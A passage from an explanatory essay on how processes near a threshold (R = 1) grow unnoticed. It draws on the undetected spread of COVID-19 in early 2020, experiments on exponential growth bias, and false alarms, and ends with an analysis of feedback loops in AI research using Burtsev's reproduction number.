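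Another observer might estimate R from the level, using the formula for a fixed R, 1/(1 − R). When R crosses one, the level is 4 and he estimates R at 0.75. Two years later, the level is 16 and his estimate is 0.94, although R is already 1.4. The formula matches every finite level above one to an R below one, so he will conclude that the process is subcritical for as long as the level is finite.

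Failed sparks can mislead in the same way. Suppose ten sparks a year arrive while R rises from 0 to 1 over five years. All 50 die out, as they must when R is below one. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every spark has the same unknown chance of survival, then gives a 16% chance that at least one of the next year's ten sparks will survive. If R rises from 1 to 1.2 over that year and k = 1, the true chance is 59%. The 50 failures provide little evidence about the next year because they happened while R was below one.

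Dibble and colleagues warn that in disease surveillance, short chains of transmission do not necessarily mean that R is below one, because a supercritical population can have only small clusters of cases for a long time. Their simulations do not address how often real observers make this mistake.

An observer who noticed that growth was accelerating could make a better estimate. In the three years before the crossing, annual growth goes from 31% to 40% to 55%, and extending that acceleration gives a level of about 44 after 3.6 years, which is still too low but much closer than 19. However, a few noisy years could easily hide the acceleration. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* estimates that R reached one after 15.6 years, when the true time was 15.3, but it uses 100 simulated records of the same decline in vaccination, and a real outbreak provides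 only one.

### What shortens the delay

The 3.6-year delay depends on the example's settings. The table shows how long the level takes to reach the same height, 100 times the original level without feedback, under different settings.

| Change to the example | Years from the crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| R rises by 0.4 a year instead of 0.2 | 2.7 |
| The inflow is ten times larger | 1.5 |
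| R stays at 0.8 for a long time, then jumps to 2 | 1.4 |

Doubling the speed of the rise halves the period before the threshold, from five years to two and a half, but shortens the delay by only about a quarter. This is because the process has less time to build up before the threshold, and reaches it at 2.8 times the level without feedback instead of 4 times. In the formulas of Dibble and colleagues, doubling the speed of the rise similarly shortens the median wait for a surviving chain by at most 29%.

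A larger inflow helps more. With ten times the inflow, the level has to grow only tenfold to reach the same height. With a hundred times the inflow, the level would already be that high at R = 0, years before the threshold, and there would be no quiet period. Reducing the inflow has a weaker effect. A tenth of the original inflow extends the delay only to 4.9 years, because R is high by then and growth is fast.

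A sudden jump shortens the delay only if it raises R far enough. If R jumped from 0.8 to 1.2 and stayed there, the level would take 5.9 years to reach 100, longer than with the steady rise. In Burtsev's model, a scientific breakthrough raises R_AI immediately by opening up room for further progress, so the gradual rise in the example poorly describes a period with such breakthroughs.

The length of each round also matters. In the example, R rises by 0.1 per round. For a virus with five-day rounds and the same yearly rise, R rises by less than 0.003 per round, so chains of infection have many rounds to build up while R is close to one. With a steady inflow, cases are 24 times the level without feedback when the virus reaches the threshold, and 100 times the level without feedback just four months later. A slow rise in R therefore produces a long quiet period only if the rounds are also long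 or if little comes in from outside.

Finally, the equation assumes that R rises at a pace that doesn't depend on the level. In Burtsev's model, R_AI depends on AI systems' current capability. At first, more capable systems pass on a larger share of their gains to their successors, which raises R_AI. Progress can then make R_AI rise faster, so the acceleration could become visible sooner than the example suggests. Later, further progress gets harder as capability grows, and R_AI falls again.

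## The spread of COVID-19 in January and February 2020

COVID-19 spread in the United States for several weeks in early 2020 before anyone there noticed. R drifted slowly towards one in the examples above, but most early estimates for COVID-19 put it between 2 and 3. Infections therefore doubled every few days, while the official counts barely rose.

### Confirmed cases and estimated infections

The first known US patient returned from Wuhan, China, on 15 January and went to a clinic in Snohomish County, near Seattle, four days later. *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* (Schuchat 2020) reports that health agencies had diagnosed 14 cases in six states by 23 February. Twelve patients had arrived from China and two were household contacts of other patients. Agencies found another 39 cases among people repatriated from abroad. The virus appeared contained,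 so officials did not recommend limits on gatherings, and more than a million people attended Mardi Gras in Louisiana in the last week of February. By about 17 March, the country had more than 6,300 diagnosed cases, according to *Lifestyle Effects on the Risk of Transmission of COVID-19*.

The table compares confirmed cases with rough estimates of how many people had caught the virus inside the country.

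| Date | Confirmed cases | Estimated infections so far |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | fewer than 15 | 100 |
| 12 February | 15 | 750 |
| 27 February | 59 | 10,000 |
| 12 March | 1,514 | 109,000 |

The count for 12 February comes from *Demographic, clinical, and epidemiologic characteristics of persons under investigation* (McGovern, Stenger and colleagues, 2021). The count for 27 February, which probably includes most of the repatriated patients, comes from *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020).

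The estimate for 12 March comes from *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, by Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020). They simulated infected travellers arriving from 1 January onwards, some of them undetected, and let each infection cause a random number of others. They fitted the simulations to the 39 deaths from local infections that health agencies had reported by 12 March. The median was 108,689 infections, with a 95% interval from 1,023 to 14.2 million. The interval is wide because 39 deaths are very little data and a small difference in R compounds over ten weeks. Even so, 82.5% of the simulations passed 10,000 infections, which is more than six times the number of reported cases.

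The earlier estimates in the table are extrapolated backwards from that median. New infections on 12 March made up about 16% of all infections to that date, which implies a doubling time of about four days. The estimates are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, since they assume the outbreak grew at the same rate throughout.

*Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that US tests had found 17 in every 1,000 infections by 14 March (90% interval 2 to 55). This is similar to the 14 in every 1,000 by 12 March implied by the median estimate from Perkins and colleagues, which was based on different data. Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues divided the world into more than 3,200 areas linked by flights and commuting. They simulated pandemics that began in Wuhan in late 2019 and kept those that matched the cases exported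 from China by 21 January.

Some estimates differ more. *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2* (Silverman, Hupert and Washburne, 2020) used doctors' reports of flu-like illness to estimate more than 8.7 million new infections in the three weeks from 8 March, if a third of infected people sought care. That is about five times what the median estimate from Perkins and colleagues would reach by the end of those weeks, even if nothing had slowed the virus.

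### Viral genomes

The virus that causes COVID-19 gains about two mutations a month, so the differences between two samples show roughly how long ago they shared an ancestor. Bedford and colleagues compared 455 viral genomes collected in Washington state between 19 January and 15 March with 493 from around the world. They found that 84% of the Washington genomes belonged to one closely related group, which suggests that most early cases there descended from a single introduction. They dated the group's common ancestor to 2 February (95% interval 22 January to 10 February) and estimated that the outbreak doubled every 3.4 days (2.6 to 4.6). The virus had therefore been spreading around Seattle for three to six weeks by 28 February, when testing first detected it there in someone who had not travelled.

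The genomes in this group looked like descendants of the virus from the Snohomish County traveller. *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America* (Worobey, Pekar and colleagues, 2020) tested that possibility by simulating 1,000 outbreaks that began with him on 15 January. In the real data, two mutations separated his virus from the group, and at first no other Washington genomes fell in between. None of the simulated outbreaks produced that pattern. Researchers later found one intermediate genome in a larger collection of about 1,000, but only about 1% of simulated outbreaks had so few side branches.

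Worobey and colleagues concluded that the first known case probably led to no lasting spread and that someone else brought the virus to Washington around 1 February (95% interval 14 January to 15 February). An outbreak that began on 1 February would be about 30 times smaller on any given day than one that began on 15 January, because the 17 days between those dates are enough for five doublings at 3.4 days each.

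Other early introductions also died out. A visitor from Shanghai started an outbreak among employees of a car-parts company in Bavaria, and German officials apparently stopped it after 16 infections by testing and isolating people quickly. The 12th known introduction into the United States, in Dane County, Wisconsin, led to no wider spread, according to *Distinct patterns of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in two nearby communities in Wisconsin, USA*. With the values that Perkins and colleagues used for R and superspreading, about half of single introductions would die out by chance, even if officials did nothing to stop them.

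### Stored samples and emergency visits

*Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* (Jorden, Rudman and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), presents several other kinds of evidence. Laboratories tested about 11,000 stored respiratory samples collected from patients in several parts of the country from 1 January onwards, and found no virus in any sample from before 20 February. Nearly half came from the Seattle Flu Study, which had been monitoring respiratory illness in the city since 2018. All 5,270 of its samples from 1 January to 20 February were negative, and its first positive sample dates from 21 February. In the week beginning that day, 8 of 1,255 samples were positive, and the week after, 29 of 1,862 were.

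These negative results limit how far the virus could have spread around Seattle, but they do not rule out some spread. With zero positives in 5,270 samples, an average of up to about 0.06% of respiratory patients could still have carried the virus over those seven weeks, with a higher share towards the end.

Bedford and colleagues estimate that about 0.05% of people in the area had the virus on 1 March, which would be about 1,750 people in a metropolitan area of 3.5 million. A single infection on 2 February that doubled every 3.4 days would have grown to only about 300 infections by then. Uncertainty about the starting date can explain the difference, because an outbreak that began on 22 January would have reached about 2,800.

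Pathologists found infections that nobody had recognised at the time. A woman in Santa Clara County, California, fell ill on 31 January and died on 6 February, and an unrelated man there died between 13 and 17 February. Neither had recently travelled abroad. The first US death recorded at the time was on 29 February, but the CDC later detected the virus in tissue from both the woman and the man.

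The model from Davis and colleagues suggests an even earlier start in some places. They date the start of local spread to when a state reaches ten new infections a day, which gives a median date in the week of 19 January for California and the week of 2 February for New York. Worobey and colleagues use genomes to date the introduction behind New York City's largest cluster to 12 February (95% interval 3 to 22 February). The two dates need not match, because the model counts spread from any introduction, while the genomes date only a group that survived and that laboratories sampled. The model's dates are also uncertain by several weeks. *Identification of the first COVID-19 infections in the US* places the first infection in California on 28 December 2019, but the genomes and stored samples show no sign of lasting spread from that early.

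### R, generation time and the curve of cases

*Early reports of epidemiological parameters of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Allen, Parry and Glass, 2021) reviewed studies published between January and April 2020. Of the 52 studies that estimated R, 33 put it between 2 and 3, but the estimates ranged from 0.3 to 14.8. Mean estimates of the serial interval, the time from one person's first symptoms to the first symptoms of someone they infect, were between four and eight days. Epidemiologists often use the serial interval in place of the generation time because infections themselves are hard to date.

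Perkins and colleagues used an R of 2.7 and an average generation time of about 5.1 days. With these values, the fixed-interval formula gives a doubling time of 3.6 days and the textbook formula gives 2.1 days. The gamma formula, with its spread matched to their generation times, gives 3.1 days, close to the 3.4 days from the Washington genomes. Their simulated outbreaks took about four days to double, probably because people without symptoms infect fewer others in their model.

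Confirmed cases grew faster than infections. Schuchat reports that they rose more than 1,000-fold in three weeks from late February, which means a doubling time of about two days. At 3.4 days per doubling, infections would have grown only about 70-fold in that time. The remaining factor of about 14 presumably came from tests finding a larger share of infections. Perkins and colleagues estimate that the share of symptomatic local infections detected rose nearly 12-fold, from 1.5% on 24 February to 17.6% on 12 March. The similarity of the two factors is limited support for this explanation, because their estimate also relies on comparing simulated infections with reported cases, and their intervals for both shares are very wide.

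The implied doubling time therefore fits the genome data but not the curve of confirmed cases. Confirmed cases rose more slowly than infections in February because there were too few tests, and faster than infections in March because testing was expanding.

### Few infections, few tests and long delays

In simulations by Perkins and colleagues, at most about 100 people a day were catching the virus in the United States in early February, in a population of 330 million and in the middle of the influenza season. That was far too few for any system that monitors symptoms to detect. Jorden and colleagues looked at 14 counties with early outbreaks and found no substantial rise before 28 February in the share of emergency visits for illness resembling COVID-19. On 1 March, about 1.1% of respiratory samples in Seattle contained the virus. Influenza was still more common than COVID-19 when Santa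 Clara County tested patients at four urgent care centres between 5 and 14 March. Among those with respiratory symptoms, 23% had influenza and about 8% had COVID-19.

Tests specific to the virus could have found it despite the background of influenza, but the CDC's criteria directed them at travellers. McGovern and colleagues list the criteria by date. Until the end of January, to qualify for testing, a patient needed a fever, symptoms in the lower airways, and either recent travel from Wuhan or close contact with a known or suspected case. In February, the CDC extended the travel criterion to the rest of China, but for most of the month travellers from outside Hubei, the province around Wuhan, had to be ill enough to need hospital care. On 12 February, it added a footnote covering severe unexplained illness without known exposure, and on 28 February it moved that rule into the main list.

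As a result, hardly anyone was looking for local spread. McGovern and colleagues matched 544 people with their test results. Of the 420 assessed by 12 February, only 15 had no known exposure through travel or contact, and all 15 tested negative. Of the 33 such people assessed from 13 to 29 February, 12 tested positive. That share is probably too high, because from 28 February state laboratories reported only their positive results to the CDC. The matched data cover more than six weeks but include only 48 people whose tests could have revealed spread from an unknown source.

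The delay between infection and death also made the outbreak look smaller than it was. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* uses an average delay of 23 days, and the distributions that Perkins and colleagues chose give about the same. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows about 50-fold in that time. In the simulations by Perkins and colleagues, people who had caught the virus by 12 March would account for a median of 827 further deaths, about 21 times the 39 reported by then. The multiple is below 50 because the first deaths in a growing outbreak are disproportionately among people who died unusually soon after infection.

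Schuchat writes that the factors behind the spread operated at once, so nobody can measure each one's contribution. The reasons people failed to notice the spread are similarly hard to separate, but rough comparisons are possible for particular places and dates.

In Seattle, the flu study was collecting about 100 respiratory samples a day. It collected its first positive sample on 21 February, 19 days after the estimated date of the main outbreak's common ancestor, but did not get the positive result until 28 February. If the study had tested every sample immediately, it would have found the virus about a week sooner, when the outbreak was about a quarter of the size. In the 19 days before 21 February, there were too few infections for a study of that size to find any.

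By 12 March, there had been about 72 infections for every reported case, according to the median estimate from Perkins and colleagues. In their model, 43% of infected people never have symptoms, and cases among the rest are reported an average of 11 days after infection. Because infections were doubling every four days, only about 18% of the infected people who would develop symptoms had been infected long enough to appear in the counts. Even with tests for everyone with symptoms, the counts would have included only about 10 in every 100 infections, and they actually included 1.4. Missing tests reduced the count by a factor of about 7, delays by a factor of about 5, and infections without symptoms by a factor of just under 2.

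The shortage of tests mattered much more on 24 February, when doctors were detecting about one in 67 symptomatic infections. These comparisons suggest that early February was calm mostly because few people were infected, that the calm lasted until the end of the month mainly because tests were scarce, and that delays still hid a large part of the outbreak in March. They rest on a central estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100.

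### Lombardy

Northern Italy noticed its outbreak about a week earlier than Seattle. Before 20 February, Italian doctors had reported only three cases, all in people who had been to Wuhan, according to *Epidemiological characteristics of COVID-19 cases and estimates of the reproductive numbers*. On the night of 20 February, a laboratory confirmed the virus in a 38-year-old man with pneumonia at the hospital in Codogno, in Lombardy. He had no relevant travel history and no known contact with a case.

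*The early phase of the COVID-19 outbreak in Lombardy, Italy* (Cereda, Tirani and colleagues, 2020) analysed the region's 5,830 confirmed cases up to 8 March. Interviews with patients and their contacts showed that some patients had fallen ill in January, the earliest on the 14th. By the time of the first diagnosis, the virus had reached most towns in southern Lombardy.

As in the United States, the first confirmed cases were a misleading guide to how fast the virus was spreading. The total rose from 28 on 21 February to more than 530 a week later, a doubling time of 1.7 days. When Cereda and colleagues dated the cases by when symptoms began, the doubling time was 2.6 days for the region and 3.1 to 3.5 days in the three main clusters. Confirmed cases also doubled every 2.6 days between 28 February and 8 March, so the faster growth in the first week probably came from contact tracers finding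 people who were already ill.

Cereda and colleagues estimate that R was below one at the very start of the outbreak in Lombardy and 3.1 during the period of exponential growth. This is the closest these studies come to showing R cross the threshold from below, but the evidence for a real crossing is weak because the early estimate depends on a few cases that interviewers identified weeks later. Cereda and colleagues acknowledge that a change over time in the share of infections that doctors report would also distort the estimates.

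### Fast growth from a small base

COVID-19 supports only part of the argument about early growth. It shows that a process far above the threshold can stay small for weeks, and that people who watch totals notice it late. Worobey and colleagues simulated Italian outbreaks that doubled every 3.4 days, and after 36 days the median outbreak had infected only 725 people. But the growth was never slow. Going from one infection to 100,000 takes about 17 doublings, or 66 days at four days each. With the same generation time and an R of 1.1, it would have taken about 20 months.

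R started above one in the countries the virus reached, rather than rising to it gradually, because most people there had no immunity. In the Chinese province of Sichuan, *The COVID-19 outbreak in Sichuan, China* estimates an R of 2.4 (95% interval 1.6 to 3.7) for 18 to 24 January, soon after the first imported cases. R fell below one there on 27 January, three days after the province declared a public health emergency. The early outbreaks therefore cannot show how much feedback builds up before a threshold, or whether observers would notice a slow rise past it.

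### Early recognition

Epidemiologists following the outbreak in Wuhan saw the danger well before it showed in US case counts. The city's health authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia at the end of December 2019. According to Bedford and colleagues, the outbreak was too small in December to send many infected travellers abroad, but large enough by January.

Researchers could use those travellers to estimate the size of the outbreak in Wuhan without relying on local tests. If one infected person in 1,000 flies abroad, three cases in other countries suggest about 3,000 infections in the city. In January, researchers at Imperial College London published an estimate of total cases in Wuhan. Allen and colleagues found that estimates of R appeared from the beginning of the pandemic, whereas most studies of the serial interval came out only in April. An R of 2 or 3 in one large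 city was a reason to expect similar growth elsewhere, even in places with hardly any known cases.

From 2 February, the United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, and air journeys from China fell by 86% between January and February. But 139,305 travellers arrived from Italy in February, when the virus was already spreading there. Sweden likewise directed its early tests at people returning from certain countries, according to *Early unrecognised SARS-CoV-2 introductions shaped the first pandemic wave, Sweden, 2020*. Officials knew that the virus could spread quickly but had little information about where it was already spreading.

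On 29 February, researchers in Seattle sequenced the virus from one local patient who had not travelled and found that it closely resembled the virus from the first US case six weeks earlier. They inferred that the virus had been spreading undetected since then and published the result at once, although they acknowledged that the patient's virus might have come from a separate introduction. The finding led to broader testing criteria and helped persuade Washington state to adopt social distancing early. Worobey and colleagues later showed that the link to the first case was probably wrong, but the virus had been spreading undetected for weeks.

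## How people misjudge early exponential growth, and the problem of false alarms

By mid-March 2020, anyone in the United States could look up the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases and see it rising. Many people still underestimated how fast it was rising and how far it would go. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias, the tendency to project growth as if it were closer to linear, with the same amount added in each period.

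The size of the error depends on how many doublings the forecast covers. Suppose someone assumes that an outbreak's current daily increase will stay the same. Their forecast will be about 15% too low after one doubling, and too low by a factor of about 130 after ten.

Just above the threshold, doubling takes so long that a straight line approximates the growth well for some time. At R = 1.05 with five-day rounds, a linear forecast for the next 30 days is only 3% too low. The bias toward linear forecasts therefore does little to explain why people miss such slow growth. They miss it mostly because of noise. The bias matters more once they have noticed the growth and try to predict how large it will become.

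### Experiments on exponential growth bias

In the best-known experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people the start of a series that grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year and asked them for its value in 1979, the tenth year. The correct answer was about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave less than half of that, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

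Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe the error with a formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^b each year, people typically extend it as though the factor were about e^(βb), with β below 0.2. For the series that ended in 1979, they would project growth of roughly 22% a year at most, when the true rate was 172%.

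*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls a seminal study in this field "seriously flawed" and warns that even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics. The 90% figure needs careful interpretation because small errors in a growth rate compound. In a five-year forecast, someone who multiplies by 2.37 each year instead of 2.72 ends up with half the correct answer. To end up below a tenth, they would have to multiply by less than 1.72, so the two-thirds of participants whose answers were that low are better evidence of a strong bias.

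In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) studied the bias during the pandemic. They ran three experiments in the second half of March 2020 with Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In the first experiment, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each day from 17 to 21 March. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over the five days by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

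The participants were guessing about the recent past, so part of their error may come from not having followed the news. They were also guessing confirmed cases, which rose faster than infections that month, so guesses that understated the growth in cases may have been closer to the growth in infections.

### Instruction, doubling times and charts

In their second experiment, Lammers and colleagues gave half the participants a three-sentence warning before they guessed, saying that many people wrongly assume steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the control group's, but still not enough. In the third experiment, everyone was told the current number of infections and that it doubled every three days, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. The correct answer was five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Participants who had to write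 down a number for every third day gave final estimates 173% higher than those who went straight to the answer. In both experiments, the participants who received help also supported social distancing more.

Earlier, however, Wagenaar and Timmers had found that showing people more of the series did not improve their forecasts, and Lammers and colleagues acknowledge that most previous studies found the bias resistant to instruction. They suggest that instruction worked in their experiments because the pandemic mattered so much to the participants. A simpler explanation for the third experiment is that the steps matched the doubling time, so participants only had to double the previous number.

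Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested how expressing growth as doubling times affects people's estimates. They asked how large an outbreak of 974 cases would be after 30 days. One group saw daily growth rates, and another saw almost identical growth expressed as doubling times. Between 111 and 116 people answered each question.

| Description of the growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share showing the bias |
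|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

At 26% a day, the outbreak adds 253 cases on the first day. If it kept adding 253 a day, it would reach about 8,600 cases after 30 days, so the median answer of 15,000 was much closer to linear growth than to the correct number. Describing the growth in doubling times raised the median answer 17-fold, but only to about a quarter of the correct number.

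Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases people would avoid by slowing growth from 26% a day to 9%. When the question was framed in growth rates, the median answer was 8,600, and the correct answer was 986,330. In an earlier experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, most participants' answers to this kind of question were smaller than the difference between their own forecasts for the faster and slower growth. People therefore underestimate the effect of a change in the growth rate, even relative to their own forecasts. This is a serious problem close to the threshold, where a small change in R can double the growth rate.

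On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that their extrapolation of straight lines was precise and largely unbiased. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each judged 20 charts of an epidemic. They underestimated growth most on charts of its later stages with a linear scale, and came near the correct number on some of the logarithmic charts. But *The exponential growth bias in graphs* reports that either scale can strongly affect people's interpretation when it does not suit the context. A logarithmic chart also makes it easy to extend the line past the point where growth will stop.

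Another approach is to show people the inverse of the growing quantity, so that the series decreases. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people made considerably smaller errors when extrapolating a decreasing series, although only about 25% of those given it as numbers matched the correct answer.

Cordes, Foltice and Langer found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy, which suggests that people often don't know when to distrust their intuition. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends writing predictions down and comparing them with what happens. He also suggests a rule of thumb that something growing by x% a week doubles in about 72/x weeks.

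### Comparisons between AI and early 2020

In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser (2025) compared public discussion of AI with the first weeks of the pandemic, when many commentators dismissed a danger that was already clear from the trend. People see an AI system make mistakes, or notice little difference between two releases, and conclude that progress is levelling off. He pointed to several years of steady exponential improvement in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and argued that a sudden stop would be very surprising.

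Schrittwieser could be right that people underestimate AI progress even if R_AI is well below one. Baseline growth can be exponential without a feedback loop if companies keep multiplying their spending on computing power.

Shumer (2026), who runs the AI writing-assistant company OthersideAI, asks readers of *Something Big Is Happening* to think back to February 2020, early in the Covid outbreak. He believes AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase. He describes telling an AI system what to build, leaving for hours and returning to finished work. He also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. He comes closest to describing a feedback loop when he says that GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, was the first to be "instrumental in creating itself". X users had viewed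 the essay 42 million times when Creative Collaboration published *The AI industry has a big Chicken Little problem* (2026), whose title refers to the fable of a chick who believes the sky is falling.

Several critics agreed that AI was changing quickly but rejected the comparison with COVID-19. Chilson and Frazier (2026), replying to *Something big is happening in AI*, wrote that the only thing Shumer got right was that something big was happening. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, wrote that capabilities are advancing fast but that the February 2020 analogy is "fundamentally wrong", and argued that economic data do not support the panic. The hosts of TBPN, a technology talk show, objected that AI will affect one sector after another, whereas COVID-19 threatened everyone at once in March 2020. TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026) added that employers had created more than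 130,000 jobs when forecasters expected 65,000. In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan, one of the hosts, recalled that people in technology already understood in February 2020 how quickly a virus could spread.

The objection about gradual effects is a good reason to doubt that AI will disrupt everyone's life within three weeks, but it is less relevant to whether AI research has begun to accelerate itself. Shumer compares the present to February 2020, when most Americans had not yet felt any effect of the virus. A feedback loop could similarly speed up AI research long before it affected employment figures. For the same reason, though, employment figures cannot support his case.

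### Growth that stopped

Another weakness of the comparison is that people remember early 2020 because the growth continued. Suppose 100 new things are small and growing, and five of them eventually become enormous. All 100 went through a quiet period of growth that most people ignored, so such a period implies only a 5% chance of becoming enormous.

In early 1976, a new strain of swine influenza infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Officials feared a pandemic like the one in 1918, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The virus never spread widely beyond the base. *Transmissibility of swine flu at Fort Dix, 1976* (Lessler, Cummings and colleagues, 2007) estimates that R there was about 1.2. The virus was apparently above the threshold among soldiers living close together, but the outbreak still ended.

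In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the CDC projected about 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if nothing changed. Much did change, including how people cared for the sick and buried the dead, and the final count for the whole epidemic was about 28,600. As an unconditional forecast, the projection would have been about 20 times too high.

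Exponential growth in a technology can also stop after many years. The clock speed of Intel's processors, the number of cycles they complete each second, rose about 600-fold between 1978 and 2002. Over the next twenty years, the highest clock speed in desktop computers only roughly doubled, because faster chips produced more heat than engineers could remove. Computers kept improving in other ways, such as by running several processors at once.

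Schonger and Sele note that exponential growth usually takes place within a limited capacity, so a logistic model, in which growth slows as it approaches a ceiling, may fit better in the long run. Early data give almost no information about where the ceiling is, because in the standard logistic model a process at 1% of its ceiling grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling.

### How much a quiet year should change the odds

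An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a calm period should change the odds of a hypothesis. The rule multiplies the prior odds by how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how likely that evidence is if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that AI research already contains a supercritical loop. She watches total AI progress, which varies randomly from year to year around its baseline. She raises an alarm only when a year's progress is above a level that only 5% of years without a loop would exceed, and she counts every other year as quiet.

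A young loop might add half a standard deviation of the usual random variation to a year's progress. If that variation is normally distributed, 87% of years with such a loop would still be quiet, compared with 95% of years without one. A quiet year therefore lowers the odds of a loop from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.87/0.95, or about 0.23, which means the probability falls from 20% to 19%.

The table gives the result for loops of different sizes, each starting from 20%.

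| Excess over baseline, in standard deviations | Chance of a quiet year with the loop | Probability of a loop after a quiet year | Probability of a loop after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 19% | 39% |
| 1 | 74% | 16% | 56% |
| 2 | 36% | 9% | 76% |
| 3 | 9% | 2% | 82% |

A quiet year is weak evidence against a loop whose effect is still small, but strong evidence against one whose effect should already be obvious. The evidence also accumulates over successive years. If the excess doubled each year, starting at half a standard deviation, three quiet years in a row would reduce the probability of such a loop to about 6%. This test would miss a loop that began in the third year.

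In this example a quiet year can never raise the probability of a loop, because a loop adds to progress and so makes quiet years less common. Early 2020 shows that calm should not reassure people much. But it is a mistake to argue that a loop is likely because AI looks calm now, as COVID-19 did then, since calm is still evidence against a loop.

Alarms are unreliable for the same reason that the absence of an alarm is. With an excess of half a standard deviation, an alarm raises the probability of feedback only to 39%, so about three in five such alarms would be false. The share of false alarms would be higher if the observer sometimes mistook a surge in spending on computing power for feedback.

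### Evidence about the mechanism

Evidence about why something is growing can change the odds far more than a low total can, as early estimates of R from Wuhan did for COVID-19. If the observer of AI research found a feedback measurement that was ten times as likely with a supercritical loop as without one, her odds that the loop is supercritical would rise from 0.23 after the quiet year to 2.3, a probability of about 70%.

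Knowing the mechanism can also help people foresee an end to growth. Engineers could measure how much heat a faster chip produced. Health workers knew that Ebola spread through care of the sick and through burials, both of which people could change.

Fort Dix is a harder case, because the alarm was false despite good evidence of a mechanism. Investigators had shown that the virus passed from soldier to soldier, but not that it would spread well enough outside the base to sustain an epidemic. Shumer's point about GPT-5.3 Codex has a similar gap, because a model that helps create itself is evidence of feedback, but not of feedback strong enough to put R_AI above one.

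## What passing one means in AI research

An outbreak at R = 0.8 shrinks by a fifth each round and eventually disappears, but AI research with an R_AI of 0.8 would still progress, because companies would keep adding computing power, money and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year.

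R_AI = 1 is therefore the threshold above which progress would speed up even if outside inputs stopped growing. Below it, with fixed inputs, progress continues but slows down, because feedback can't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

People often confuse this threshold with other milestones. In a research note, two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper point out that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI research, feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or AI that improves itself without humans. Passing R_AI = 1 requires strong feedback but not full automation. Humans could still do much of the work above the threshold, and fully automated research could stay below it if ideas became hard enough to find.

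### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks, so a 1% improvement means that the same tasks cost about 1% less. Four quantities determine how such an improvement affects later research. The values in the table are invented.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive gain, a | How much the improvement would raise research productivity if researchers could use all of it | 1.6 |
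| Transmitted fraction, χ | The share of that gain that reaches successor systems | 0.5 |
| Frontier hardening, σ | How much harder the improvement makes further progress | 1 |
| Delay, τ | The time until the improvement affects later research | 6 months |

With these values, a 1% improvement could make later research 1.6% more productive, but only half of that gets through, or 0.8%. The easiest remaining ideas are now also gone, which makes research 1% less productive. The reproduction number compares the two effects:

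R_AI = χa/σ = 0.5 × 1.6/1 = 0.8.

If χ rose to 0.75 with the same AI system, the gain would be 1.2% and R_AI would be 1.2. The threshold therefore does not correspond to a particular level of capability. Two companies with the same model could be on opposite sides of it if one was better at testing and using the model's ideas.

The transmitted fraction is also different from autonomy. Burtsev notes that it can be high when people take part in the research, provided they check and adopt AI contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous system can have a low fraction if its results fail evaluation or never make it into the next model. The fraction may also fall as AI-written research grows, if human reviewers or computers for experiments cannot keep up.

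### How fast a small lead grows

We can find the growth rate near the threshold by comparing two histories that are identical except for a small extra improvement researchers make in one. We call the resulting lead in capability ξ and the current pace of progress v. Baseline growth is the same in both histories, so it cancels out.

The lead has two effects. It makes further progress harder, which slows the leading history by vσ times the current lead. It also makes research more productive after a delay, which speeds that history up by vχa times the lead as it was τ years ago. Together,

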